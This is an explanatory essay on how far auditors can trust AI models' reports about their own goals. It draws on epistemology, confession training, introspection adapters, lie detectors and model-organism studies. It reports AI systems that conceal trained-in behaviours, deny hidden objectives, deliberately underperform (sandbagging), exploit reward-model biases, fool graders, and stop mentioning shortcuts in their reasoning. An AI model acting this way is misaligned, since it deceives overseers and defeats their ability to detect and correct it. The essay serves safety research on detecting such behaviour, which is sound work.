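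### Defending the principle

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend the KK principle by connecting knowledge with carrying information in normal conditions. On Greco's account, someone knows something if conditions are normal and she is in a state that, in normal conditions, occurs only when that thing is true. For example, in normal conditions a working thermometer reads 20 degrees only when the room is at 20 degrees, so a reading of 20 in those conditions carries the information that the room is at 20 degrees. Because the reading carries this information whenever conditions are normal, it also carries the information that it does so, and the KK principle follows.

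Greco's account has trouble with stopped clocks. Suppose a traveller glances at a station clock that stopped at 12:05, and by luck it is 12:05. She knows other things, such as that she has hands, so on Greco's account conditions must be normal. But then she also knows the time, which seems wrong. Greco could say that conditions can be normal for one belief and abnormal for another. But then they might be normal for knowing the time and not for knowing that one knows it, so the principle would need a further argument. The account is also of limited use in an audit, because auditors are often unsure whether conditions are normal.

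Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether she needs her address book, so she goes through her friends' addresses one by one and concludes that she knows them all. In effect, she follows the rule "If p, believe that you know that p". If she knows p, the conclusion is true, but she could easily have applied the rule to something she merely believed. Das and Salow argue that this threatens her knowledge that she knows the addresses only if the basis of her belief is described in certain ways, and they defend a description on which it doesn't.

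Immerman defends a related view from the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, who held that whatever gives someone a piece of knowledge also puts them in a position to know that they have it. For example, someone who sees her cat on the couch is in a position to know that she knows it is there, without first having her eyes tested.

Even if these defences succeed, they only show how someone who already knows something can also know that they know it. A model that does not know its goal cannot discover it by following Das and Salow's rule. An auditor who hears the model's answer needs to test how reliably the model can identify its goal, whether or not the model needs to do so itself.

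### Knowing something that one probably does not know

Williamson argues that a person can know something while being far from knowing that she knows it. He imagines someone looking from a distance at an unmarked dial with a single hour hand, which can point to any second. At four o'clock, she can know that the dial shows a time between 3:55 and 4:05, but nothing more exact. At one second past four, the range she could know about would run from 3:55:01 to 4:05:01, so she could no longer rule out a time after 4:05. She therefore knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it is exactly four o'clock. Her evidence at four o'clock leaves 601 equally likely positions open, so although she does know that the time is in that range, the probability on her evidence that she knows it is only 1/601, or about 0.17%.

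This calculation treats a person's evidence as everything she knows, but Williamson shows that a separate margin for evidence would give much the same result. He also considers someone who is unsure how wide her margin is. If it is equally likely to be narrower or wider than she needs, the probability that she knows is still at most one half.

The same reasoning applies to the imagined model, though the effect is much milder for a plain claim such as "I have this goal". At a strength of 0.58, the model knows that it has the goal. Its evidence leaves open strengths from 0.506 to 0.654, and it would know at those above 0.574, which make up 54% of the range. If it reported the probability that it knew, it would give 54%, even though it does know. An auditor who accepted only answers that the model was confident it knew would reject some answers that it did know, but this might still be sensible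 if a mistake would be very harmful.

### An agent that disagrees with itself

Developers often have models check their own work, but Agolli argues against requiring an agent to drop every conclusion it judges to be unjustified. In his example, an agent correctly works out from a software library's code that one of its functions has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns the agent that investigations like this one are usually faulty, without pointing to a mistake. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it, a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

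The process that decides which conclusions the agent keeps may use information that the agent lacks when it assesses itself, so what sounds like a malfunction may not be one. Agolli imagines 1,000 warnings, 900 of them correct. The agent keeps a conclusion when a certain internal signal is present, which happens in 95% of cases of sound reasoning and 5% of cases of faulty reasoning. When the agent assesses its own reasoning, it cannot use this signal and relies on a different clue.

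| What the agent does | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion and approves of it | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion but disapproves of it | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion but approves of it | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion and disapproves of it | 3 | 836 |

The agent's assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but 836 of these are faulty conclusions that it drops anyway. A rule requiring it to drop every conclusion it disapproves of would change only the 101 cases in the second row, and the assessment is wrong in 57 of them. If keeping a sound conclusion earns a point and keeping a faulty one loses a point, the agent scores 50 without the rule and 37 with it.

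Its disapproval is still useful. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 it disapproves of are faulty, compared with one of the 39 it approves of. Suppose each check deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting the 101 conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, and checking them first would earn 36.8. Agolli therefore recommends that disapproval trigger a check, and that it force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves its results in cases of conflict.

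A developer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its assessments agree. But the agent can reach agreement by dropping good conclusions or by approving of whatever it keeps. Agolli constructs two sets of 1,000 cases that would earn the same reward. In both, the agent disapproves of every conclusion, keeps 140 of them, and has reasoned soundly in 100 cases. Making the agent drop all 140 loses 50 points in the first set, where 95 of them are sound, and gains 50 points in the second, where only 45 are.

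Agolli found no study that trains a model for this kind of agreement, but related experiments have gone wrong in two ways. Models that reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

The numbers in the example are invented, and Agolli writes that the evidence does not show that any current system is like this agent. Existing experiments measure whether a model's answers are correct, but a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. The early washing-machine checkpoint is a partial parallel. It chose according to weights that it could not yet report accurately, but it was not assessing its own reasoning.

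Agolli's point about disagreement matters for goals even without his numbers. Suppose a model's self-reports match its behaviour on 95% of ordinary questions. An auditor could not use that figure to decide what to believe when the model denies having a hidden objective but its behaviour suggests it has one. She would need to collect such conflicts in model organisms and count how often the self-report was correct in those cases.

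## What can honesty training teach a model to say about its goals?

If developers could train a model to describe itself honestly, its denials would conflict with its behaviour less often. For this training, they need a rule for which answers to reward. An obvious candidate is that a model should say only what it knows about itself.

### A rule that nobody can always follow

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson defends this rule for assertions in general, arguing that people should assert only what they know. The rule explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion. It also explains why nobody should flatly tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost just because the odds were against it. The claim is almost certainly true, but the speaker doesn't know it.

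A model can't always tell whether it is following this rule. In the earlier worked example, a goal counts as present at a strength of 0.5 or more, but the model knows that it has the goal only at 0.574 or more. At 0.58 the model may say yes under the rule, but it can't know that the answer is allowed, because it can't know that it knows it has the goal. The same answer would break the rule at 0.57, although the model's state is almost identical.

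Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, argues that every rule has this problem. A rule tells people what to do when some condition holds. She calls a rule lucid if a competent person who knows it can always know which available actions would comply with it. If people sometimes can't know whether a condition holds, and this is true of every condition, then no rule is lucid. Changing the rule to "say only what you believe about yourself" would not help, because people can't always know what they believe either.

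Readers who distrust the cold-morning argument may have other reasons to accept Srinivasan's premise. She cites psychologists and philosophers who argue from experiments that people misjudge their own mental states even when they reflect carefully. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, says that philosophers widely reject the idea that we always know our own minds.

A rule can be useful even if people can't always know whether they are following it. Srinivasan's example is a Passover rule that the host should set one more place than there will be guests. Sometimes the host can't know how many places that is, because a guest may stay away or may bring a friend. Usually she can know, and then the rule guides her well. In the same way, "say only what you know" can guide a model whose goal is clearly strong or clearly absent.

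Srinivasan also argues that people can break any rule blamelessly. The practical concern for developers is whether a penalty can teach the model anything. If they penalise "yes" at a strength of 0.57 and reward it at 0.575, the model probably can't learn to tell the two cases apart, so training would only make it more or less likely to say "yes" in both.

Developers can soften the rule by rewarding a model for admitting doubt. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing and "I can't tell" earns 0.8. The model then scores best by saying "I can't tell" whenever its chance of being right is below 80%, which in the worked example means at strengths between about 0.465 and 0.535. The model can't always tell which side of these new limits it is on, but a mistake near them loses few points. At 0.53, answering yes or no earns 0.77 points on average, only 0.03 less than admitting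 doubt.

Trainers could also ask the model for the probability that it has a hidden objective, then penalise it by the square of the difference between its answer and the truth, which is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't. The model then does best by giving the probability that its information supports. For example, if 10% of models have a hidden objective and a model has no other information about whether it is one of them, its best answer is 10%.

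| What the models report | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.10 |
| 10% every time | 0.09 |
| 100% if they have a hidden objective, 0% if not | 0 |

A model with no information about itself can do no better than report 10%, which is honest but gives an auditor no new information. The rule gives models a strong incentive to find out whether they have a hidden objective, but no way to find out. Developers can also use the rule only on models whose objectives they already know.

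### Rewarding confessions separately

A model that takes a shortcut has an incentive to hide it if admitting it would lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. The model first answers the user, and the developers reward the answer as usual for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. They then send a further message asking for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions and objectives its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

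A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used a quarter of the training for confessions and kept those examples separate from the task training examples.

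OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and making up facts. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of bad answers it failed to confess to depends on how many were bad. It would be about 9% if half the answers were bad, but 44% if only a tenth were.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might not learn to fool the grader of its confessions too. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then has the higher expected reward. When the model has to confess, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, by insisting that the solution is real. But it can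 easily point to the place where it cheated, and the grader can easily check this. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, it has a higher expected reward than lying again.

An experiment with a weak grader supports this. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to fool the grader about its answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

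However, the argument assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. Barak and colleagues say that confessing is easiest when the misbehaviour was intentional, because the model can then supply evidence of it. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

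Confession training is unlikely to correct such mistakes if the grader misses them too. The grader has no independent record of whether the model followed its instructions, and judges the confession by the evidence the model offers. If a goal influenced an answer but the model doesn't recognise this and the grader sees no sign of it, the grader will probably reward the model for saying that it followed all its instructions.

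Admitting to an action is also easier than admitting to the goal behind it. Barak and colleagues tested whether a model would deliberately do badly on a test after reading that a score above 50% would stop its developers from releasing it. Confession training seemed to make the model's confessions worse in this experiment. When the researchers read the missed cases, they found that most were borderline. The model had admitted to submitting wrong answers, but not to doing so to avoid scoring above 50%.

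When the model had misbehaved, training also made it more likely to state that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. This is an improvement for clear violations. But if a goal has barely affected an answer, "I'm not sure" may be the best available report, and a measure that counts only full admissions would score it as a failure.

Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to one kind of misbehaviour when asked about it, but leave out others it wasn't asked about. They also note that the confessing model can draw on the activations it had while answering, including reasoning it never wrote down. It is not yet clear how much this helps, so they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. If it did equally well on both, there would be little reason to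 think it was using anything beyond the text.

### Objectives written in the instructions

*Spilling the Beans* tests whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit to a hidden objective. The researchers collected 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, for a total of 770. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make occasional mistakes and then admit them.

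Next, they gave the model long tasks, such as organising a trip, along with a second objective to keep confidential. When asked, the model always denied having a second objective before the fine-tuning and nearly always admitted it afterwards. Its F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. This score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of admissions that are true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of an objective's details, depending on the task, while the original GPT-4.1 revealed none.

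This is a large effect for such a small set of examples. But the model could repeat the objective from its instructions, and it admitted to an objective whether or not it had managed to carry it out. In another test, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the fine-tuned model then answered the questions from the record. The fine-tuned model detected the hidden objectives almost as well as before, though it recovered fewer details. So a model that had not done the task could give much the same answers by reading the record.

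The fine-tuning seems to have made GPT-4.1 more willing to reveal what it had read. The researchers warn that the results might not hold for objectives that a model acquires in training, because it might learn to pursue such an objective without being able to describe it. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, GPT-4.1 followed the developer 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% of the time after. The model may therefore be more open partly because it is less likely to follow instructions, including instructions to keep a secret, although the researchers doubt that this is the main cause.

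### Adapters that describe learned behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues trained models to report behaviour that was in their weights rather than their instructions. They first made several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single introspection adapter to work with all of them. At each step, they attached it to some of these versions, asked general questions such as whether the model had any unusual habits, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct descriptions more likely. The adapter A minimises the average of

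−log P(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A),

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gives version i its behaviour, x is the question and y is the correct description. A is the same for every version, so it can't supply the right description by itself. It has to make the network use information from Δᵢ.

In a final stage, the researchers had the adapter describe versions they had held back, and another model scored the descriptions. They then trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible inventions, but it still produces many false alarms.

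The main test was on the 56 AuditBench models, whose makers had trained them not to disclose their behaviour. With the adapter attached, 50 of them described the behaviour correctly in at least some of their answers, which is a generous standard. An AI agent that could make ten guesses about each model identified the behaviour 59% of the time when the adapter was one of its tools, and 53% of the time with the next best tool.

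Even a tiny adapter can help a model describe its own behaviour correctly. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions about 2.4 times as common. A minimal adapter on one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's success rate. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapters mostly bring out an ability the models already have. This is plausible because such a small change has little capacity to create a new way for the model to learn about its behaviour.

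The adapter was less successful with behaviour that had been part of the model from the start. In two tests, models described a behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers if the researchers had added it after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% if it had been present throughout the adapter's training. Even these lower rates are well above the 0% that models managed without the adapter. But a goal that developed during a model's ordinary training would also be there from the start, so an adapter might often miss it.

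Training examples also affect what the adapter readily reports. Adding models with harmless behaviour, such as a safety-conscious medical adviser, to the training set lowered the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the adapter learned to expect good behaviour. In signal detection terms, its criterion for reporting bad behaviour may have become stricter.

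### The aim behind the habits

Even with an introspection adapter, the model organism with 52 habits reported only 16 of them and never reported their shared aim of exploiting reward models. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had more success with the same model organism in *Split Personality Training*.

Their method also uses an adapter, but they leave it off while the model answers. They then turn it on and ask the model to review its answer and give a verdict of pass or fail. Because the adapter is off during the answer, training it can't change the behaviour the model has to describe, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on reports about itself can. They trained the adapter on thousands of reviews of misbehaviour, none of which involved the 52 habits.

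| Reviewer | Answers with a habit that it caught | Clean answers that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model organism without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model organism, adapter on for the answer and the review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The model organism, adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% |

In the third row, the network reads the finished answer again with the adapter on.

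Ordinary Llama caught almost half of the answers, so an outsider can detect some of the habits. But it could not have known why the model organism had them. With the adapter, the model organism often gave the reason. In one review, it said it had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favours answers that do. When the researchers asked it to talk about itself in an empty conversation, it often listed the biases it had learned to exploit.

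Dietz and colleagues therefore obtained something close to the aim that the introspection adapter had missed, which suggests that the network contained the information. However, the model had probably learned about the aim from its training text. Its makers had trained it partly on invented documents about reward models and their biases, and its reviews often mention an invented Oxford study by name. Like the model with an objective in its instructions, it already had a description of its aim. The result doesn't show that a model could describe an aim that no text had described to it.

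The last two rows are also some evidence against the idea that the reviews depend on a record of what the model was thinking. When the adapter is on only for the review, the network works from the activations it had while writing the answer. Rereading the answer with the adapter on changes those activations slightly, yet the reviews were more accurate. This may be because an adapter that is on throughout can learn to mark suspicious parts of the answer for the review to use. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

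The method worked poorly for made-up statistics unless the researchers included them in the training. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model knows it is acting against a user's interests when it flatters them, but may invent a statistic without registering that it is false. If so, a model that invents a statistic may have no known falsehood to report.

### Willingness and access

An honest model's report can still be wrong if the part of the network that produces the report has no access to the goal. In confession training and *Spilling the Beans*, the models mostly admitted to things they could read in the conversation or had done knowingly. The introspection adapters went further by getting models to report behaviours stored in their weights, but they worked best on behaviour that someone had recently added.

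Results from Blandfort and Pawar suggest that for ordinary behaviour, greater willingness to disclose would not be enough to make models' self-reports accurate. Models usually understated their own harmful behaviour, by 19 percentage points on average when they had only a description of the situation. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour also avoided the need for an embarrassing figure, and it predicted behaviour better than any other question based on a description alone. Even so, the correlation between these predictions and the model's actual behaviour was only 0.22.

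Training can sometimes let a model access preferences that it couldn't access before. Atkinson and colleagues improved a model's reports of its preferences about washing machines by training only the early layers, without rewarding honesty.

Their experiments also suggest a way to test what honesty training does. The early checkpoint that chose well but reported badly had no reason to hide its preferences about noise or price. Researchers could give it confession training on unrelated tasks and then ask about those preferences again. If its reports became more accurate, the training would have improved its access to its preferences. If its reports did not improve but it admitted cheating more often, the training would have affected only its willingness to disclose.

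A model that mainly seeks reward will confess honestly when it expects the grader to reward honesty, as the argument from Barak and colleagues implies. A grader can check an admission of cheating against the answer, but it has no similar way to check a denial of a hidden goal. Honest confessions about cheating are therefore weak evidence that the same model would be honest about its goals.

### How to label borderline cases

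Most of these methods need examples of correct reports, and for a goal that is only just present, it isn't obvious which report is correct. *Spilling the Beans* includes an experiment on a related problem, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to say that this answer was false, which was correct, mostly did not lead it to admit to hidden objectives. Training it to say that the answer was true, as it apparently believed, largely restored its admissions.

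Honesty seems to carry over to new situations only if the training examples match what the model believes, even when those beliefs are wrong. Dietz and colleagues used a similar principle when they chose examples for their reviews. They tried to include only faults the model was aware of, because otherwise it might learn to predict what a critic would say instead of reporting what it knew.

This principle is hard to apply to goals. Researchers can find out what a model believes about a quiz question by asking it several times, but to find out what it believes about its goal, they have to rely on the self-report they want to improve. Even when they know how strong the goal is because they implanted it, they don't know whether the model can detect it at that strength.

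Suppose developers count a model as having a goal when the goal's strength is above 0.5, so they label a model at 0.51 "yes" and a model at 0.49 "no". Both labels are correct by that definition. But if the models can't detect so small a difference, the examples teach them to give a definite answer when they can only guess. Leaving out such cases would avoid this, but then the point where a model switches from "no" to "yes" would depend on how it happens to generalise from the clear cases.

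A better label might describe how often the goal affects behaviour. Researchers could set an adapter to an intermediate strength and count how often the model acts on the goal. If it does so in 30 of 100 tasks, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%, so a fair label would be "in roughly a fifth to two fifths of such tasks". This label doesn't depend on a cutoff between having the goal and lacking it. The ends of that range are imprecise too, but a small error in them would hardly mislead an auditor.

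Labels based on what the researchers intended are riskier. Some of the models that Shenoy and colleagues used to train an adapter never showed their intended behaviour in tests, so the adapter learned to make them claim habits they apparently lacked. Leaving these models out made no clear difference to the adapter's performance. Including such models could matter more if developers trained an adapter mostly on weak goals, since many more of the labels might be false. Developers can't avoid the problem by rewarding a model whenever its report agrees with its behaviour, because the model could change either one to make them match.

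### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also accidentally make a model less open. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, as Google intended, or by writing about them less.

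Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

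If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

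Neither figure shows whether the model was less aware of its shortcuts at the end or had only stopped writing about them. Confessions carry the same risk. If developers penalised a model for the misbehaviour it confessed to, it could raise its reward by confessing less. OpenAI's method avoids this only as long as a confession never lowers the reward for the answer, so developers can't use confessions directly to train the misbehaviour away.

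## How much weight can a safety evaluation put on a model's account of its goals?

Honesty training may make a model more likely to discuss its goals, but an auditor still has to decide how much to rely on its account. She can treat that account as one piece of evidence among many or as the main support for a claim that the model is safe.

Cooney and colleagues draw this distinction for lie detectors, which are tools for judging whether a model believes what it says. Their "weak hope" is that a detector can serve as one of many auditing tools. It would then need only a moderate signal, and could be useful even if it picked up something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Their "strong hope" is that a detector can support claims like a at least 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

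Even a perfect lie detector would only show whether a model believes what it says, and a model can have a goal without believing that it does. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a hidden goal, four of those 10 don't know about it, and all 100 deny having one. The detector would catch the six that know. Of the 94 models that passed, four would still have a hidden goal.

Cooney and colleagues focus on the strong hope partly because a model may have to be aware of the most dangerous goals to pursue them. A model that carries out a complicated plan across many separate conversations without getting caught probably has to know what it is planning. This argument is plausible for elaborate sabotage, but less so for a tendency like reward-seeking, which could do harm without any plan.

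### Can a lie detector check a denial?

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. One is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation, including the model's written reasoning, and rates how confident it is that the model lied. The other three are classifiers that the researchers trained separately for each model. The answer classifier reads the model's activations while it gives its answer. The follow-up classifier reads them while the model replies yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes on each of 50 further yes-or-no questions.

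The researchers first tested prompted lies by instructing models either to be honest or to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71).

The trained lies come from 13 model organisms that reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it in their answers. One is the model that secretly treats its user as a woman. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths problems, but only those in English. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.5.

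| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Answer classifier | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up classifier | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On trained lies, two of the classifiers did little or no better than guessing, partly because of where their thresholds were set. The researchers had set each classifier to flag 1% of answers in ordinary chat. The answer classifier still scored a randomly chosen trained lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, so it could partly distinguish the two, but its threshold was in the wrong place. To move the threshold, an auditor would need examples of the kind of lie she is looking for.

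Fine-tuning also seems to make lies harder to detect. When the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a model's instructions instead of training it in, the follow-up classifier scored 0.85. The other two classifiers still performed at about chance, so they failed on this kind of secret however the model had acquired it.

A score of 0.65 is somewhat useful as evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a goal, and the denial passes a detector that correctly classifies 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers. The chance that the model is lying falls to 5.6%, which is still too high to claim with 95% confidence that the denial is honest. If the auditor had started at 50%, it would fall only to 35%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

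### Proving that a lie was a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers have to know which of a model's answers are lies. For each lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose, and the tests leave out lies where the model's belief never shows up anywhere.

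Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the organism's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They note that this favours the judge, because it reads the same reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before answering, the judge scored only 0.53 even on prompted lies.

The reasoning might also be phrases the organisms had learned to repeat. To check this, the researchers gave them new tasks in which the hidden belief mattered but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. An organism from an earlier study, which was supposed to believe its user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

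Other tests have had problems with their labels. One dataset counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in neutral settings but incorrectly when the question is framed as harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and that model disagreed with the listed answer for 34% of the supposed lies. They also found an apparent calibration mistake in the released code for a well-known detector. Correcting it reduced the share of lies that the detector caught from 96% to 73%.

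Even with perfect labels, a developer making the strong claim would have to assume that lies in the test were at least as hard to catch as lies in real use. That could be false if the model recognised the test and lied more clumsily there, or if the developer's own training had put more pressure on the model to evade detection than the researchers had put on their model organisms.

### Confessions to goals that are not there

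Models can confess to goals they don't have, as well as deny goals they do have, so an auditor can't simply trust a confession. Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary Llama 3.3 70B a set of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and its training. The answers they print include four false confessions, though their summary describes five. The model said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, and no when asked whether it had a secret one.

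They put the same questions to the model organism with 52 habits, which does have a hidden objective. For 11 of the printed questions, the correct answer was yes for the organism and no for ordinary Llama. The organism answered yes to three of these and ordinary Llama answered yes to four. In this small test, a yes was no evidence of a hidden objective.

Models differ greatly in how readily they make false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked models 11 questions, mostly about deliberate underperformance. Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models gave none.

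A false confession can also be detailed. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Their control was a student whose teacher had no implanted behaviour. They used a system prompt to press this student to name a goal, told it that it was in a simulation where honesty had no consequences, and asked what it would admit. The student said that it put self-replication and gathering data ahead of helping users, and that it aimed to become a critical node in a global network of AI, though nobody had trained it to have these goals.

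The prompt seems to have caused most of this, because the original Llama model also invented goals under it, typically maximising user engagement. To test whether an auditor would be fooled, Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original model's answers to 50 questions and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It correctly concluded that there was none in only 8% of trials, compared with 49% and 53% with two gentler system prompts.

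Pushing a model towards honesty can have a similar effect. Sheshadri and colleagues took the difference between their models' activation patterns for honest and deceptive answers, and added it to the models' activations. The altered models often claimed to be misaligned in ways they weren't, and an AI agent investigating them followed false leads. The agent identified the implanted behaviour in 22.3% of its attempts when it could use this technique, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the models.

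### What changes how often a model confesses

How often a model confesses to a real hidden behaviour can also vary widely with the question and with how researchers trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that AuditBench models trained on invented documents confessed more readily than those trained on sample conversations, both before and after training to conceal the behaviour. Most of the models trained on conversations did not confess reliably even before the concealment training. At that stage, they had more likely learned the behaviour without learning to describe it than learned to conceal it.

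Prasanna and colleagues questioned 14 of the document-trained models under three system prompts. They also distilled each one into a student by training the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B only on that model's answers to general chat questions. The table shows the average share of answers in which the model confessed to the implanted behaviour. For the students, it uses the point in training when each confessed most.

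| System prompt | Original models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's name and maker | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Presses the model to name a goal | 22% | 65% |

The students apparently picked up the behaviour, and knowledge of it, faster than they learned to hide it. They didn't need examples of the behaviour in their training data. One of the original models becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, which a single reply can't show. Its student was trained only on single replies, yet it described the pattern in over 80% of its answers under the most insistent prompt. Removing every training example that displayed a hidden behaviour also did not significantly change the confession rates.

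An auditor could use this by questioning a student of the model she suspects. The method works best when the student starts from the same underlying model as the teacher. Students based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B confessed in only 18% of answers under the most insistent prompt.

It also did much worse on models whose concealment training had used a method called KTO, which rewards examples of silence and penalises examples of confessing. These models confessed in 0.3% of answers under the most insistent prompt, and their students in 7%. The training may have made them better at hiding the behaviour or damaged their access to it. Prasanna and colleagues used a tool that turns a network's activations into descriptions in words. When they had the models begin an answer about a secret goal, the tool's descriptions named the implanted behaviour 32% to 41% of the time for the other models but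 only 5% to 6% for the KTO models. The researchers think reduced access is the more likely explanation, but they don't rule out stronger concealment. The two explanations call for different responses, and an auditor can't determine from a confession rate which is right.

### What one answer is worth

Shenoy and colleagues measured how often models report sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), both when they have been trained to do it and when they haven't. They applied an introspection adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. In an earlier exercise, ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, the two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours.

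Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model sandbags, and gets one response. If it says that the model sandbags, the chance becomes

(0.01 × 0.330)/(0.01 × 0.330 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 0.8%. It may help to imagine 10,000 models, of which 100 sandbag. About 33 of those 100 would say yes, but so would about 1,564 of the other 9,900. The answer is a real clue, but a weak one.

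Asking the same model many times may do little to show whether it sandbags, because models that do not sandbag can differ in how often they say yes. If every model that sandbags said yes exactly 33.0% of the time and every other model exactly 15.8% of the time, then 33 yes answers out of 100 would raise the chance that a model sandbags from 1% to almost 99%. But the 15.8% is an average over many models. Suppose one in ten models that do not sandbag says yes about a third of the time, and the rest say yes about 14% of the time. The average is the same, but 33 yes answers now raise the chance only to about 9%. Further questions would measure more precisely how often this model says yes, but would not show whether it sandbags or is one of the other models that say yes about as often. To find that out, researchers need to test more models.

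The AuditBench models all have hidden behaviours, so 15.8% is not the false-alarm rate for ordinary models. Shenoy and colleagues say that their adapters tend to falsely report behaviours from their training examples, especially when attached to the unmodified model. Those examples included sandbagging, so the rate for ordinary models could well be higher.

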